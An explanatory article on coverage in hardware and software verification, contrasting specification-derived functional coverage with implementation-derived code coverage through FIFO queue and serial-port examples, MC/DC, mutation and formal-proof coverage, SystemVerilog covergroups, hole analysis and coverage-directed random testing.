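# Functional and Implementation Coverage in Verification, and Their Use for Trained Models

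## What is coverage, and what are its two sources?

Coverage measures how much of something a set of tests has exercised. Engineers who test chips and software report it as a percentage, such as 90% of the lines in a program or 90% of the situations listed in a requirements document. These two figures can mean quite different things, because the lines come from what somebody built and the situations from what somebody wanted. Chip designers have worked with this distinction for decades, but it is much less settled for systems that contain a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from lines that a person wrote.

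Engineers use coverage in verification, the work of checking that an implementation matches its specification. The specification describes the intended behaviour, usually in prose. The implementation is the design as built, which is source code for software and code in a hardware description language for a chip. Tools later turn the chip's code into circuits. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confusion Persists In Verification Terms* distinguishes verification from validation, which checks whether the specification was correct. A chip can match an incorrect specification, so verification alone doesn't establish that the design is right.

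Bennett and Eder (2025), in *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification*, cite estimates that verification takes up to 70% of a chip's development time. They add that specifications are often incomplete, so much so that some engineers regard them more as statements of intent than as a rigorous reference.

### What happens in a test

Suppose a chip has a queue with eight entries that acts as a buffer between two parts working at different speeds. One part writes words into the queue and the other reads them out in order of arrival, so engineers call it a FIFO, for "first in, first out". The specification requires the queue to reject any further write when all eight entries hold unread words.

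Before the queue is manufactured, an engineer tests it by running its description in a simulator. This description is called the design under test. Bennett and Eder prefer "design under verification" because no physical device exists yet, but the older term remains in use. The inputs that a test applies are called the stimulus, which for the queue is a sequence of writes and reads. The checker is the part of the test that determines whether the observed behaviour is correct; software testers often call it an oracle. For the queue, a checker can keep its own list of the words written and compare each word that comes out. For a processor, the checker is more likely to be a reference model, a second description of the same behaviour whose outputs are treated as correct.

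No team can run every possible test. If each of the queue's eight entries holds 32 bits, the queue holds 256 bits and can have 2^256 different contents, or about 10^77. A simulator that had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27. Mathematical methods such as model checking can prove that a rule holds for all inputs and states, but Bennett and Eder describe them as computationally infeasible for complex designs, and simulation remains the most widely used method. In the lecture *Coverage Part I*, Eder describes simulation as based on "limited execution samples", and coverage is a way of describing those samples.

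### The coverage model

A coverage model is the full list of items to exercise, together with the rule for deciding when each one counts as exercised. Each item is called a coverage point, or a "bin" in chip verification. Eder's *Coverage Part II* defines a point as an event of interest that an observer can detect during simulation. For example, a write arriving while the queue is full is a coverage point.

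Regehr, a computer scientist, gives the general form: a coverage metric is a function that maps each execution to a set of targets. Write M for the set of all points in the model and c(t) for the points that test t exercises. The coverage of a set of n tests is then

coverage = |c(t₁) ∪ c(t₂) ∪ … ∪ c(tₙ)| / |M|

A point outside every c(t) is a coverage hole. By the formula, adding a test can never lower coverage. A test that reaches only points already reached by earlier tests leaves coverage unchanged, however different it is in other respects. Coverage also depends on the denominator, which somebody had to choose.

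*Formal-Verification-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Non-Intrusive Last-Mile Coverage Closure* (Liu, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from an encryption block of OpenTitan, an open-source chip design. The tests reached 261 of 271 points, or 96.31%. A formal tool had proved that no permitted input could reach two of the points, and excluding those two raised coverage to 97.03%.

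Teams use coverage numbers to decide when to stop testing. *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) describes a coverage criterion as a stopping rule. Under statement coverage, for instance, testing may stop once every statement of the program has run. *Coverage Cookbook*, a handbook for chip engineers by Allan, Chidolue and colleagues, divides the question "Are we done?" into two questions that need separate lists of items to check. The first is whether the team verified all the features and requirements in the test plan, and the second is whether any lines of code or structures in the design never ran.

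### Two sources, and two ways to make a list

Coverage is the share of a set of items that the tests have exercised. For functional coverage, the items are derived from a specification of intended behaviour, and for implementation coverage, they are derived from the built design, which may be code, a circuit or a network. The most familiar form of implementation coverage is code coverage, which a tool computes from source code, for example by counting the statements that ran. Certification standards call it structural coverage.

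Code coverage came to chip design from software testing. It transferred easily because a hardware description is also source code and, as Eder notes, the same models fit almost any programming language. Functional coverage developed as a named practice in chip verification in the 1990s. In 1992, Yoav Hollander began developing e, a language for writing chip tests, which let engineers declare which values and events the simulator should count. Specman, the tool built around e, launched publicly at the Design Automation Conference in 1996, according to *Why Do We Need a Verification Language?* (teamspecman, 2016), a post by the Cadence group that now maintains the tool. Two years later, at the same conference, IBM researchers presented *User Defined Coverage* (Grinwald, Harel and colleagues, 1998), and IBM sought a patent on a tool for measuring coverage against user-defined models. The older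 hardware languages, Verilog and VHDL, had no built-in functional coverage points, as the trade site Design & Reuse points out, but Verilog's successor, SystemVerilog, has them.

Those histories encouraged people to treat "functional" as meaning "written by hand" and "code" as meaning "automatic". Piziali's textbook *Functional verification coverage measurement and analysis* (2004) is usually credited with separating the two ideas. It classifies coverage models by source, which is either the specification or the implementation, and independently by method of creation, which is explicit if an engineer defines the points and implicit if a tool extracts them. All four combinations exist, and the queue has an example of each.

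| Source of the points | An engineer defines them | A tool extracts them |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A write arrives while the queue is full | The "if" part of each rule in a machine-readable specification |
| Implementation | The write position wraps from the last memory slot to the first | Each line of the queue's source code |

The top left and bottom right cells are the common ones. As an example of the top left, UT Austin's *VLSI-1 Class Notes* (2018) use a serial receiver that must check the parity and validity of incoming data. An engineer reads the requirement and writes down the cases that matter: data of 5, 6, 7 or 8 bits, with parity off, even or odd. In the bottom right, a tool parses the code and lists its lines, so nobody has to write anything down. According to Eder, the tool can also recognise common structures such as state machines, queues and pipelines, and apply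 ready-made models to them.

The bottom left cell causes the confusion over names. The queue's specification contains nothing about memory slots. The designer stored the words in a ring, where slot 0 follows slot 7, and knows from experience that mistakes are common at the wrap, so the designer writes a coverage point for it by hand. That point is explicit, and it comes from the implementation. If a colleague later rebuilds the queue as a chain of registers, the point no longer applies, while "a write arrives while the queue is full" still does.

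Such points are common in practice. Eder says that functional coverage models cover internal states, among other things. Liu and colleagues worked with two hand-written OpenTitan coverage models, of 271 and 2,277 points, both called functional coverage. Their method starts by extracting the design signals or internal state variables that a chosen point samples. A published figure for "functional coverage" may therefore partly measure the implementation, and readers can find out only by reading the list of coverage points.

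The top right cell is the rarest, since it needs a specification that a program can read. Suppose the queue's rule exists as a formal statement: if a write arrives while eight words are unread, the "refused" signal must rise. A tool can count the "if" part as a coverage point by itself. Ammann and Black, in *A Specification-Based Coverage Metric to Evaluate Test Sets*, define a metric on the formal specification as a whole. To build such a metric, a program can make small changes to the rules, one at a time, such as turning "eight" into "seven". Each altered rule becomes a coverage point, and a test exercises the point if its run satisfies one version of the rule and breaks the other. A test does this for the "seven" rule if it writes an eighth word while seven are unread and the queue accepts it.

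### Two faulty queues

In version A of the queue, the programmer forgot the rule about full queues. The code that handles a write is

```
write(word):
    memory[tail] = word
    tail = (tail + 1) mod 8
    count = count + 1
```

A test that writes one word and reads it back runs all three lines of this code and passes, so code coverage of the write routine is 100%. But if nine writes occur with no reads in between, the ninth overwrites the oldest unread word. Further work on code coverage will not lead anyone to this failure, because the fault is a missing line, which code coverage cannot report as unexecuted. This is a fault of omission, meaning that the implementation lacks a required behaviour.

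Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives an example from everyday software. A function can return a fatal error, a recoverable error or success. The calling code handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Tests that produce a fatal error and a success reach 100% coverage. A test for the recoverable error would expose the bug, but it wouldn't increase coverage, so it would look redundant to anyone who prunes tests by coverage.

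A list drawn from the specification does better on version A. It includes the point "a write arrives while the queue is full", which the one-word test leaves as a hole, and an engineer can see from the hole which test to write next. The list contains this point only because somebody put the rule in the specification. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) extends the term from code to designs and requirements. If the requirement is missing, a list derived from the requirements will not contain the point either.

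Version B has the check. It also has something that a programmer added while hunting a bug and never removed:

```
write(word):
    if count == 8: refuse and stop
    memory[tail] = word
    tail = (tail + 1) mod 8
    count = count + 1

command(code):
    if code == 90:
        head = tail
        count = 0
```

Command 90 empties the queue and discards its contents. The specification does not mention the command, so no point on a specification-based list concerns it. The tests can write to an empty queue, a half-full queue and a full one, read everything back in order, pass every check and reach 100% functional coverage without ever sending the command. It is an unintended function, meaning behaviour in the implementation that is not required. Code coverage helps indirectly, because the lines under `command` show up as never executed and somebody has to explain why they exist. But if a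 randomly generated test happens to send a 90, those lines count as covered even if nobody noticed that the queue lost its contents.

### Exercised is not the same as correct

A test of version A could write nine words in a row and end without reading any of them. The point "a write arrives while the queue is full" would then count as exercised, and code coverage of the write routine was already complete. Both figures can be 100% even though the queue has destroyed a word, because the test ended before the error could reach the output and never checked whether the queue refused the write. Saarland University's *Advanced Coverage Criteria* states, "Coverage measures what is executed, not what is checked".

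This applies equally to both sources, and good practice accounts for it. Bennett and Eder count a coverage model as closed only when the tests have reached every element and the team has observed the correct behaviour. The UT Austin notes group stimuli, checks and coverage points under each design requirement, so that the team plans them together. The coverage percentage, however, is calculated from the coverage points alone.

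Vedantam (2026), in *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design*, tested a queue whose write and read sides ran on separate clocks, with periods of 10 and 15 nanoseconds. Vedantam's own tests reached 33 of the coverage model's 36 points, but the test code contained a mistake. In three phases, the code that requested reads ran on the write clock, so the queue occasionally performed extra reads and the data came out wrong. Vedantam had used the tests for more than 50 days before adding a monitor that checked the data during whatever stimulus was running, and the monitor found the mistake. A list of states to reach does little to expose such a mistake, because a wrongly timed read can still reach them. After the correction, 1,000 runs with different random seeds produced no mismatch.

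In the same project, a language model wrote the tests that reached the last three coverage points and brought coverage to 100%. Vedantam attached the monitor by hand to one of those tests, and all 463 checks passed. The other generated tests never ran under the monitor, so it is unknown how many of them reached their points with invalid stimulus.

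## How is coverage measured from an implementation?

Before any test runs, a code coverage tool parses the source, lists the statements and inserts a counter beside each one, a step called instrumentation. The compiled program adds one to a counter each time execution passes it. Consecutive statements can share a counter if execution cannot enter or leave the sequence partway through, because then either all of them run or none do. When the tests finish, the program saves its counters to a file and the tool matches them to the source lines. Any line whose counter is still zero is a coverage hole.

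Chip simulators count lines in the same way. They can also track individual wires, because they already compute the value of each signal. Coverage depends only on whether each count is zero, but Eder points out that the full counts also show which lines run most often and are therefore worth speeding up.

### One piece of code, four percentages

Eder's lectures use code from a serial port, which sends a word one bit at a time. The port can add a parity bit, chosen to make the number of 1s odd or even so that the receiver can detect a flipped bit. It ends each word with one or two stop bits. In simplified form, the code is

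```
if parity == ODD or parity == EVEN:
    parity_bit = compute_parity(data, parity)
else:
    parity_bit = 0
wait
if stop_bits == 2:
    end_bits = 11
    wait
```

For this code, Eder gives figures of 100% statement coverage, 75% path coverage and 50% expression coverage. Three tests are enough to produce those figures, and a fourth raises path and expression coverage to 100%. The table adds one test per row.

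| Test added | Statement | Branch | Path | Expression (first `if`) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd parity, two stop bits | 6 of 7 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| No parity, two stop bits | 7 of 7 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| No parity, one stop bit | 7 of 7 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Even parity, one stop bit | 7 of 7 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Two tests complete statement coverage, although neither uses a single stop bit. The second `if` has no `else`, so skipping it runs no additional line. Branch coverage also requires a test that skips it, because each outcome of an `if` is a separate coverage point. The difference would matter if, for example, `end_bits` kept its value from the previous word.

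A path is a complete route through the code. Two `if` statements with two outcomes each give four paths. After three tests, the port has not sent a parity bit with a single stop bit, so that path is still uncovered. Twenty such statements in a row give more than a million paths, and a loop can make the number unlimited, so full path coverage is impractical for most programs.

Expression coverage, also called condition coverage, counts each part of a Boolean expression as covered once it has been both true and false. After three tests, `parity == EVEN` has never been true, and the other measures don't detect this because odd and even parity follow the same path through the code. The percentage depends on the counting rule. A tool that counted "true" and "false" as separate points would report three of four, or 75%, for the same tests.

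After the fourth test, every coverage figure is 100%, but no test has combined even parity with two stop bits. If both parity tests sent the same data word, `compute_parity` could also be wrong for most other words.

### Conditions that matter on their own

Engineers call each true-or-false input of a Boolean expression a condition and the overall result a decision. For the decision `a or b`, write TF for a test in which a is true and b is false. Eder lists the tests that satisfy successively different criteria:

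| Criterion | What the tests must do | Tests for `a or b` |
|---|---|---|
| Decision coverage | Make the decision true and false | TF, FF |
| Condition coverage | Make each condition true and false | TF, FT |
| Condition/decision coverage | Do both of these | TT, FF |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition affects the decision on its own | TF, FT, FF |
| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination | TT, TF, FT, FF |

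In its strict form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires a pair of tests for each condition, between which only that condition changes and the decision changes with it. For the decision "a or b", the pair for a must keep b false, because a true b makes the decision true whatever a is. With the value of a written first, the pair for a is TF and FF, and the pair for b is FT and FF. Both pairs include FF, so the smallest set that meets the requirement has three tests.

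MC/DC's additional requirement can expose mistakes that condition/decision coverage misses. Suppose the specification calls for `a or b` and the programmer writes `a and b`. TT and FF satisfy condition/decision coverage of the faulty code, which gives the right answer both times. MC/DC for `a and b` requires TT, TF and FT, and the code gives the wrong answer for TF. But MC/DC doesn't catch every wrong operator. If the specification calls for "one or the other, but not both" and the programmer writes `a or b`, the code passes the three tests MC/DC requires (TF, FT and FF) and would fail only on TT.

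In the serial port, odd, even and no parity correspond to TF, FT and FF, so the fourth test also completed MC/DC for the first `if`. TT is impossible because parity cannot be both odd and even, so no set of tests could achieve multiple condition coverage.

A decision with N conditions has 2^N combinations, but MC/DC needs at least N + 1 tests. We can draw each test as a dot and each condition as a line joining the two tests in its pair. The N lines cannot form a closed loop, because a trip around a loop returns every condition to its starting value. Any condition that changed would have to change at least twice, but each condition changes along only one line. A drawing with N lines and no loop has at least N + 1 dots. For a chain of `or` conditions, N + 1 tests are enough, because one test can make every condition false and each of the others can make a single condition true. With ten conditions,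 this means 11 tests instead of 1,024.

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how to check by hand for MC/DC, which certification guidance requires for the most critical class of airborne software.

### Signals, states and data

Toggle coverage, which suits circuits better than line coverage does, records whether each one-bit signal has changed from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. The queue from the earlier examples stores 256 bits, which gives 512 coverage points. A test could reach them all by filling an initially zeroed queue with words of all 1s, emptying it and filling it again with words of all 0s. If the designer had swapped the wires for two bits of every word, this test would still pass, because all the bits in each word are the same.

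All-values coverage requires a multi-bit signal to take every possible value. Since a 32-bit signal has over four billion values, engineers use this metric only for small signals, such as the one that stores a state machine's current state.

A state machine is a circuit that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them by fixed rules. State coverage is the share of states that the tests visit, and transition coverage is the share of moves that the tests trigger. Suppose the queue's control logic has the states "empty", "partly full" and "full". Apart from resets, there are four moves between these states, two as the queue fills and two as it empties. A test that writes eight words and stops visits all three states but triggers only two of the four moves. A tool can also count sequences of moves, but the number of possible sequences grows as quickly as the number of paths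 through a program.

Data-flow coverage pairs each place where the code sets a variable with each place where the code later uses that value. In the queue, `count` holds the number of unread words. Both writes and reads set it, and the next write uses it to decide whether the queue is full. A test that fills the queue, tries a ninth write and then reads everything back can execute every line of the read and write routines. But it never writes after a read, so it does not cover the pair in which a read sets `count` and a write uses it. If the read routine failed to lower `count`, the queue would refuse words it had room for, and this test would miss the fault. Eder distinguishes uses in a calculation, such as `count + 1`, from uses that decide a branch, such as `count == 8`. A team can require tests for either kind or both.

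### From running a line to noticing its effect

Ranjan, Weber and Hanna, in *On Verification Coverage Metrics in Formal Verification and Speeding Verification Closure*, divide verification into stimulating the design, propagating the effects to an observable point, and checking the response. The metrics above concern the stimulus. A line can run and compute a wrong value that has no visible effect because later code overwrites or ignores it.

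In 1996 Devadas, Ghosh and Keutzer proposed a coverage metric that accounts for error propagation. The simulator tags the value an assignment produces as possibly wrong and follows the tag through later calculations. Adding 5 to a tagged value keeps the tag, but multiplying by 0 removes it, because the product is 0 whether or not the value was wrong. An assignment counts as covered only if its tag reaches an output. According to Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi's *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* (2001), Fallah and colleagues later computed this metric during simulation and generated input sequences to cover chosen tags.

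Suppose the serial port transmits the parity bit only when parity is on. The line `parity_bit = 0` runs in two of the four tests, so it has statement coverage. But its tag never reaches an output, so the line lacks observability-based coverage. No test can change this, because the line has no effect on the output. For other lines, a longer test might carry the tag to an output, but a checker might still not monitor that output.

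Mutation coverage uses actual errors instead of tags. A tool makes copies of the code, each with one small change, and runs the tests on them. Eder gives typical changes: `+` becomes `-`, `>` becomes `>=`, one variable replaces another, or a loop boundary moves by one. Each altered copy, called a mutant, is a coverage point. A test covers a mutant if it distinguishes it from the original code.

Suppose a mutant of the queue advances the write position by two slots instead of one. A test that writes one word and reads it back gets the correct word from slot 0, but the write position is now 2 when it should be 1. This is called weak detection, because the difference is visible only inside the design. If the test writes two words before reading them back, the second word goes into slot 2 while the queue reads slot 1, so the output is wrong and the detection is strong.

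Eslinger, Hupcey and Tusinschi, in *How to Avoid the Pitfalls of Mixing Formal and Simulation Coverage*, describe a version of mutation coverage for chips in which an altered design, or mutant, counts only if one of the team's checkers catches the error. They consider it stronger than any other type of coverage because it measures whether the checkers catch errors as well as whether the tests exercise the design. It also takes a lot of computation, since a thousand mutants can mean a thousand more runs of the test suite. Some mutants are impossible to detect, and somebody has to recognise them and remove them from the list. For example, changing `count == 8` to `count >= 8` makes no difference in a queue whose count never exceeds eight.

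### Coverage of a proof

Model checking verifies properties, which are formal statements about a design, such as "every request is eventually granted". It examines all the states that the design can reach, so there is no point measuring the share of states visited, but the set of properties may still be incomplete. Hoskote, Kam and colleagues (1999), in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking*, start from the observation that a bug can go undetected in an exhaustive proof if it violates none of the verified properties.

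One way to measure coverage is to change the design and check the property again. Let F be a design that satisfies a property φ, and let F′ be identical to F except that an output signal q has the opposite value in one state w. The property covers w with respect to q if F′ no longer satisfies φ. If F′ still satisfies φ, then φ places no requirement on q in that state, and checking φ would not detect an actual error there.

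Repeating the proof for every state and signal is slow. Hoskote and colleagues give a faster algorithm for a restricted class of properties, but Chockler and colleagues found some of its results counterintuitive. Two logically equivalent properties can have different coverage, and a statement that is true of every possible design can count as covering some states. For circuits, they suggest instead fixing a signal at 0 or at 1 everywhere and checking whether the proof still holds. If it does, either the specification is incomplete or the circuit contains something redundant. They exclude input signals because the design does not control them.

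Software metrics need some adaptation before they work for proofs. Deleting a branch and rerunning a successful proof doesn't show whether the proof depends on that branch, because a property that holds for all behaviours of a design also holds when there are fewer behaviours. In *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi (2003) therefore look for vacuous success, in which a property holds only because part of it never applies. Their example is the rule that each grant to one user is followed by a grant to a second user. If removing the state that contains the first user's grant means that user never receives one, the rule holds trivially, and the state counts as covered.

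Ranjan and colleagues report that engineers did not adopt the methods from the 2003 paper, partly because of the computing time. A faster approximation uses the cone of influence, which is all the logic that could affect the signals in a property. A tool finds this logic by following the wiring backwards from those signals. Ranjan and colleagues applied the approximation to a chip interconnect with 362 properties and 38,633 coverage points. Of these points, 4,655 (12%) lay outside the cone of every property. Nearly 10,000 points lay in the cones of five or fewer properties, and almost all of them concerned the flow of data through the interconnect. The team had specified the control logic much more thoroughly than the data paths.

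Logic inside the cone could affect the property, but the proof may not need all of it. The proof core is the smaller set of logic that the proof used. Eslinger and colleagues give the example of a state machine with a property that at most one of its outputs is active at a time. The proof needed some of the output assignments but none of the bits that store the state, so the property, though correct and proved, established almost nothing about the state machine.

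When a proof runs out of time or memory, the tool may still have shown that no violation occurs within a certain number of clock cycles. Ranjan and colleagues give the example of a property checked for 137 cycles, with 1,200 coverage points in its cone. The design can reach 865 of them within 137 cycles, and 55 are unreachable, so coverage is 865 / (1,200 − 55), or 76%. The design can reach another 230 points within 191 cycles. Extending the proof that far would raise coverage to about 96%, which gives the team a reason to continue and a target depth.

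Some tools use "coverage" for a simpler measure. FVM's *Coverage metrics in formal verification* defines assertion coverage as the percentage of assertions proved, so a project with a single trivial assertion could reach 100% by proving it.

### Why proof and simulation figures do not add up

In simulation, a line is covered if it ran, while in a proof-core report it is covered if the proof of some property needed it. Suppose a simulation runs 90 of a block's 100 lines, and the proof of one property needs 25 lines, including the 10 that never ran. A merged report would show 100% coverage, but 75 lines would count only because they ran, and 10 only because the proof needed them.

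Merging also makes it easy to close a coverage hole without testing anything. In an example from Eslinger and colleagues, an engineer has one line left to cover, which sets an internal signal according to an input. The engineer writes a property that restates the line, and the tool proves it. Combined coverage rises to 100%, but the property corresponds to no requirement.

Ranjan and colleagues note that the two methods also differ in their inputs. A simulation gets its inputs from code that imitates neighbouring parts of the chip, while a proof considers all inputs that its assumptions allow, and many checkers written for simulation do not work in a proof. Eslinger and colleagues recommend closing coverage separately for each method and merging the data only for final reports. A team that wants to divide the work can assign whole modules to one method or the other. A design can still have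 a bug when both methods reach 100% coverage. In another example from Eslinger and colleagues, a state machine could stay in one state for longer than the three cycles allowed, but the only property checked concerned its outputs. Mutation coverage exposed the gap, because altering the relevant logic made no property fail.

### Code that no test can reach

A coverage hole may mean that somebody forgot a test, or that no test can reach the code. For example, programmers sometimes add a default case to a list that already includes every possibility, as a precaution against later changes. Eder advises against measuring code that was never meant to run, and recommends marking it with a tag that makes the tool ignore it.

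Exclusions can change measured coverage considerably. In the interconnect studied by Ranjan and colleagues, 1,374 of the 38,633 points were unreachable even before the team added its detailed assumptions about inputs, so without exclusions no set of tests could have covered more than 96.4%. The tool could not determine whether another 533 points were reachable.

Each exclusion also depends on somebody's judgement or assumptions. When the team added its full set of 506 assumptions, 428 more points became unreachable. Comparing the two reports reduced these to 77 distinct cases, most of which had a known explanation. The tool traced one of the few unexplained cases to three assumptions that together forced two parts of a transaction to arrive in a fixed order. The real chip allowed either order, so every proof under those assumptions had omitted legitimate behaviour. Excluding the point as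 unreachable would have hidden the mistake. Similarly, an ignore tag on the queue's leftover debugging command would raise code coverage by removing the only sign that the command existed.

Eder says verification plans generally aim for 90% or 95% statement, branch or expression coverage, and advises against going below 80%. Covering the last few percent can take a lot of work, and the team might find more bugs by spending that time on other techniques. Eder recommends higher targets for small units than for whole systems, because many other parts may depend on a low-level routine. A small uncovered percentage can still be a lot of code. In Eder's example, 95% coverage of a media gateway with about five million lines of code would leave 250,000 lines that had never run.

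## How is coverage built from a specification?

Functional coverage usually starts when an engineer reads a requirement written in prose. For the queue, the requirement is that it must refuse writes when full. The engineer adds this to the verification plan, a document that lists the features to test and how the team will know it has tested them.

Litterick, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Coverage*, recommends that the plan state what to record, when to record it and under what conditions. With the requirement and its check added, the queue's entry might look like this:

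| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Refuse a write when all eight entries hold unread words |
| What to record | The number of unread words (0, 1 to 7, or 8), and whether a read arrives in the same cycle |
| When | At each clock edge with a write request |
| Condition | The queue is not in reset |
| Check | The "refused" signal rises, and the eight stored words later come out intact and in order |

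Test plans often lack the detail needed to write coverage code. *Coverage-Oriented Verification of Banias* (Gluska, 2003) reports that many of Intel's test plans for a laptop processor were good enough for writing tests but described conditions only in general terms. Engineers interpreted them differently, and some of the resulting coverage code was wrong.

### The coverage code

In SystemVerilog, the plan's entry becomes

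```
covergroup write_cg @(posedge clk iff (write && !reset));
    fill: coverpoint unread {
        bins empty  = {0};
        bins partly = {[1:7]};
        bins full   = {8};
    }
    reading: coverpoint read {
        bins no  = {0};
        bins yes = {1};
    }
    both: cross fill, reading {
        ignore_bins no_word = binsof(fill.empty) && binsof(reading.yes);
    }
endgroup
```

The first line names a group of coverage points and sets its sampling event, which is when the simulator records values. Here, that is every rising clock edge with a write request and no reset. The next line selects `unread` as a value to record. This is the number of words in the checker's own list, so it does not depend on how the designer built the queue.

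A SystemVerilog `coverpoint` is a variable to watch, and each `bins` line under it defines one coverage point. The range `[1:7]` puts seven values into a single point because the engineer expects the queue to behave the same way for all of them. The `reading` lines record whether a read arrives in the same cycle as the write. The `cross` line pairs each fill-level point with both values of `reading`, which gives six combinations. The `ignore_bins` line removes one of them, on the assumption that the part reading from this queue always waits until there is a word to read.

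One of the five remaining combinations is a write and a read arriving together at a full queue. The read frees an entry, so perhaps the queue should accept the write. The requirement doesn't settle this, so the engineer has to ask before writing the check. Almost all the engineers in Gluska's survey similarly said that working on coverage forced them to study the design in detail, and that they wrote more creative tests as a result.

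The fragment doesn't check the queue's behaviour. In *Navigating The Functional Coverage Black Hole*, Sprott, Marriott and Graham want every piece of functional coverage to have an associated check in the same section of the plan. Some checks need several coverage points. Litterick gives the example of a rule that A must cause B or C. The check passes even if A always causes B and never C, so the team needs separate points for "A caused B" and "A caused C" to show that both have happened.

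### Cross-product models

The `cross` line is a small case of a cross-product model. Eder describes such a model as having four parts: a story that says what the team wants to test and why, a list of attributes, the possible values of each attribute, and restrictions on which combinations are legal. If D₀, D₁, …, Dₘ₋₁ are the sets of values for m attributes and R is the set of illegal combinations, then the coverage model is

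M = (D₀ × D₁ × … × Dₘ₋₁) \ R

The multiplication signs denote the Cartesian product, the set of all ways to choose one value from each set. For the queue, the sets have three and two values and R has one member, so 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 points remain.

Eder's larger example is a switch and cache unit from an IBM mainframe, which handles commands from the machine's processors. The story is that commands and responses from many active processors can compete for the unit's internal pipelines and create unexpected conditions. The model has five attributes: 31 commands, 16 responses, 2 pipelines, 8 processors and 2 command generators in each processor. The number of combinations is

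31 × 16 × 2 × 8 × 2 = 15,872

One of them is (20, 01, 1, 5, 0), which means that generator 0 of processor 5 sent command 20, and the unit handled it in pipeline 1 and returned response 01.

Most of the combinations cannot occur. Each command allows only some of the responses, the designers did not implement certain command-response pairs, and some commands run only in pipeline 1. These restrictions leave 1,968 legal points. If the impossible combinations had been counted too, a perfect set of tests would have scored 12.4%. None of the restrictions involves processors or generators, so each of the 16 generators should have 123 legal points.

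According to Eder, the boundary between legal and illegal combinations is often unclear at first, and teams correct it as results arrive. If a test reaches a combination marked illegal, either the design has a fault or the restriction is wrong. If no test can reach a combination marked legal, a restriction may be missing. In SystemVerilog, reaching an `illegal_bins` entry raises an error, but the simulator silently discards anything under `ignore_bins`, so a mistaken `ignore_bins` line can go unnoticed. Sprott and colleagues still advise using illegal bins sparingly and relying on checkers to detect incorrect behaviour.

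Every new attribute multiplies the size of the coverage model. On Banias, the team crossed the fields of consecutive bus transactions and got several million combinations. The holes showed no clear pattern, and the coverage percentage hardly moved. The team replaced the model with several smaller crosses, each covering a small part of the original. Engineers who build scenario models for driving face the same growth when they combine road types, weather and traffic.

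### Sequences over time

Some requirements concern the order of events. In SystemVerilog, an engineer can describe a sequence directly:

```
cover property (@(posedge clk) refused ##1 read ##1 write);
```

Each `##1` means "one clock cycle later", so a test covers this point when the queue rejects a write, receives a read in the next cycle and receives another write in the cycle after that. If the read routine failed to lower the queue's count, the queue would wrongly reject the last write. A test can run every line of the code without producing this sequence.

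Sprott and colleagues describe an audio chip that has to switch from music to an incoming phone call, which may require muting one source while gradually raising the volume of the other. Tests could cover every volume setting, the mute and the gradual change separately, and still miss an order of operations that produces an unwanted sound. There are usually too many orders to list, so the team has to choose the ones that matter most.

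### Finding the pattern in the holes

After many tests, a cross-product model can still have hundreds of holes. Suppose no test of the IBM unit switches on generator 1 of processor 5. A plain report would list 123 uncovered points with various commands, responses and pipelines, and a reader could easily miss what they have in common.

Hole analysis looks for large groups of uncovered points that share values. Lachish, Marcus, Ur and Ziv introduced methods for this in *Hole Analysis for Functional Coverage Data* (2002). In the example, a tool could replace the 123 lines with one entry, (∗, ∗, ∗, 5, 1), where an asterisk stands for any legal value. To find this hole, the tool can fix a few attributes at a time and check whether the tests covered any matching point. It starts with the fewest fixed attributes, so it finds the largest holes first and can skip the smaller ones inside them. A tool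 can also merge holes that differ in one attribute. For example, (20, 01, 1, 5, 0) and (20, 01, 1, 6, 0) become (20, 01, 1, {5, 6}, 0).

A hole that spans a whole generator suggests that somebody left a setting off, while an isolated uncovered point is more likely to be a rare case. Real projects have many crosses, and *Debugging Functional Coverage Models* warns that analysing each one separately can mislead. It extends the method to groups of crosses and ranks holes by how much coverage resolving them would add.

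### Random tests and the feedback loop

Writing a test by hand for each of 1,968 points would take too long. In constrained-random generation, an engineer writes rules that legal inputs must satisfy and gives weights to the choices. A program called a constraint solver then picks random values that fit. *Coverage Directed Test Generation for Functional Verification using Bayesian Networks* (Fine and Ziv, 2003) shows a settings file from the IBM mainframe work that gives reads and writes a weight of 20 each and a combined read-modify-write command a weight of 5. With these weights, the generator chooses reads four times as often as the combined command.

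The weights largely determine which points the tests reach. Suppose that in each cycle a test of the queue requests a write with probability 1/4 and otherwise a read, which it skips if the queue is empty. Let P(k) be the share of cycles that start with k unread words. Over a long run, the queue must go from k to k + 1 words as often as it goes back, so

1/4 × P(k) = 3/4 × P(k + 1)

Each fill level is thus a third as common as the one below it. The queue is full in one cycle out of 9,841, and a write arrives at a full queue about once in 39,000 cycles. If the engineer raises the probability of a write to 3/4, a write arrives at a full queue in half of all cycles. But the queue then hardly ever becomes empty again after the start, so no single setting suits both ends of the range.

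The team therefore runs many random tests, merges their coverage, studies the holes, changes the constraints or weights, and repeats the process. Engineers call this coverage-directed generation. Bennett and Eder report that about 70% of real projects use it, and that an industrial generator can have over 1,000 constraints.

The Banias team began measuring coverage about halfway through verification, when simpler random testing had started to find fewer bugs. Its coverage model had 1.3 million conditions. Gluska estimates that coverage took 12% of the staff effort spent on verification, and about 15% of the new random tests came from studying the results.

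Coverage rises quickly at first and then slows, partly because random tests keep returning to points that earlier tests have reached. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NOVA*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which every hit is equally likely to land on any of n points. After r hits, the expected number of covered points is

n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)^r)

With 100 points, about 230 hits cover 90 of them, and the next nine take another 230. Real designs need more hits because some points require a rare combination of inputs. Peng and colleagues add that constraint solvers tend to return similar solutions in successive calls.

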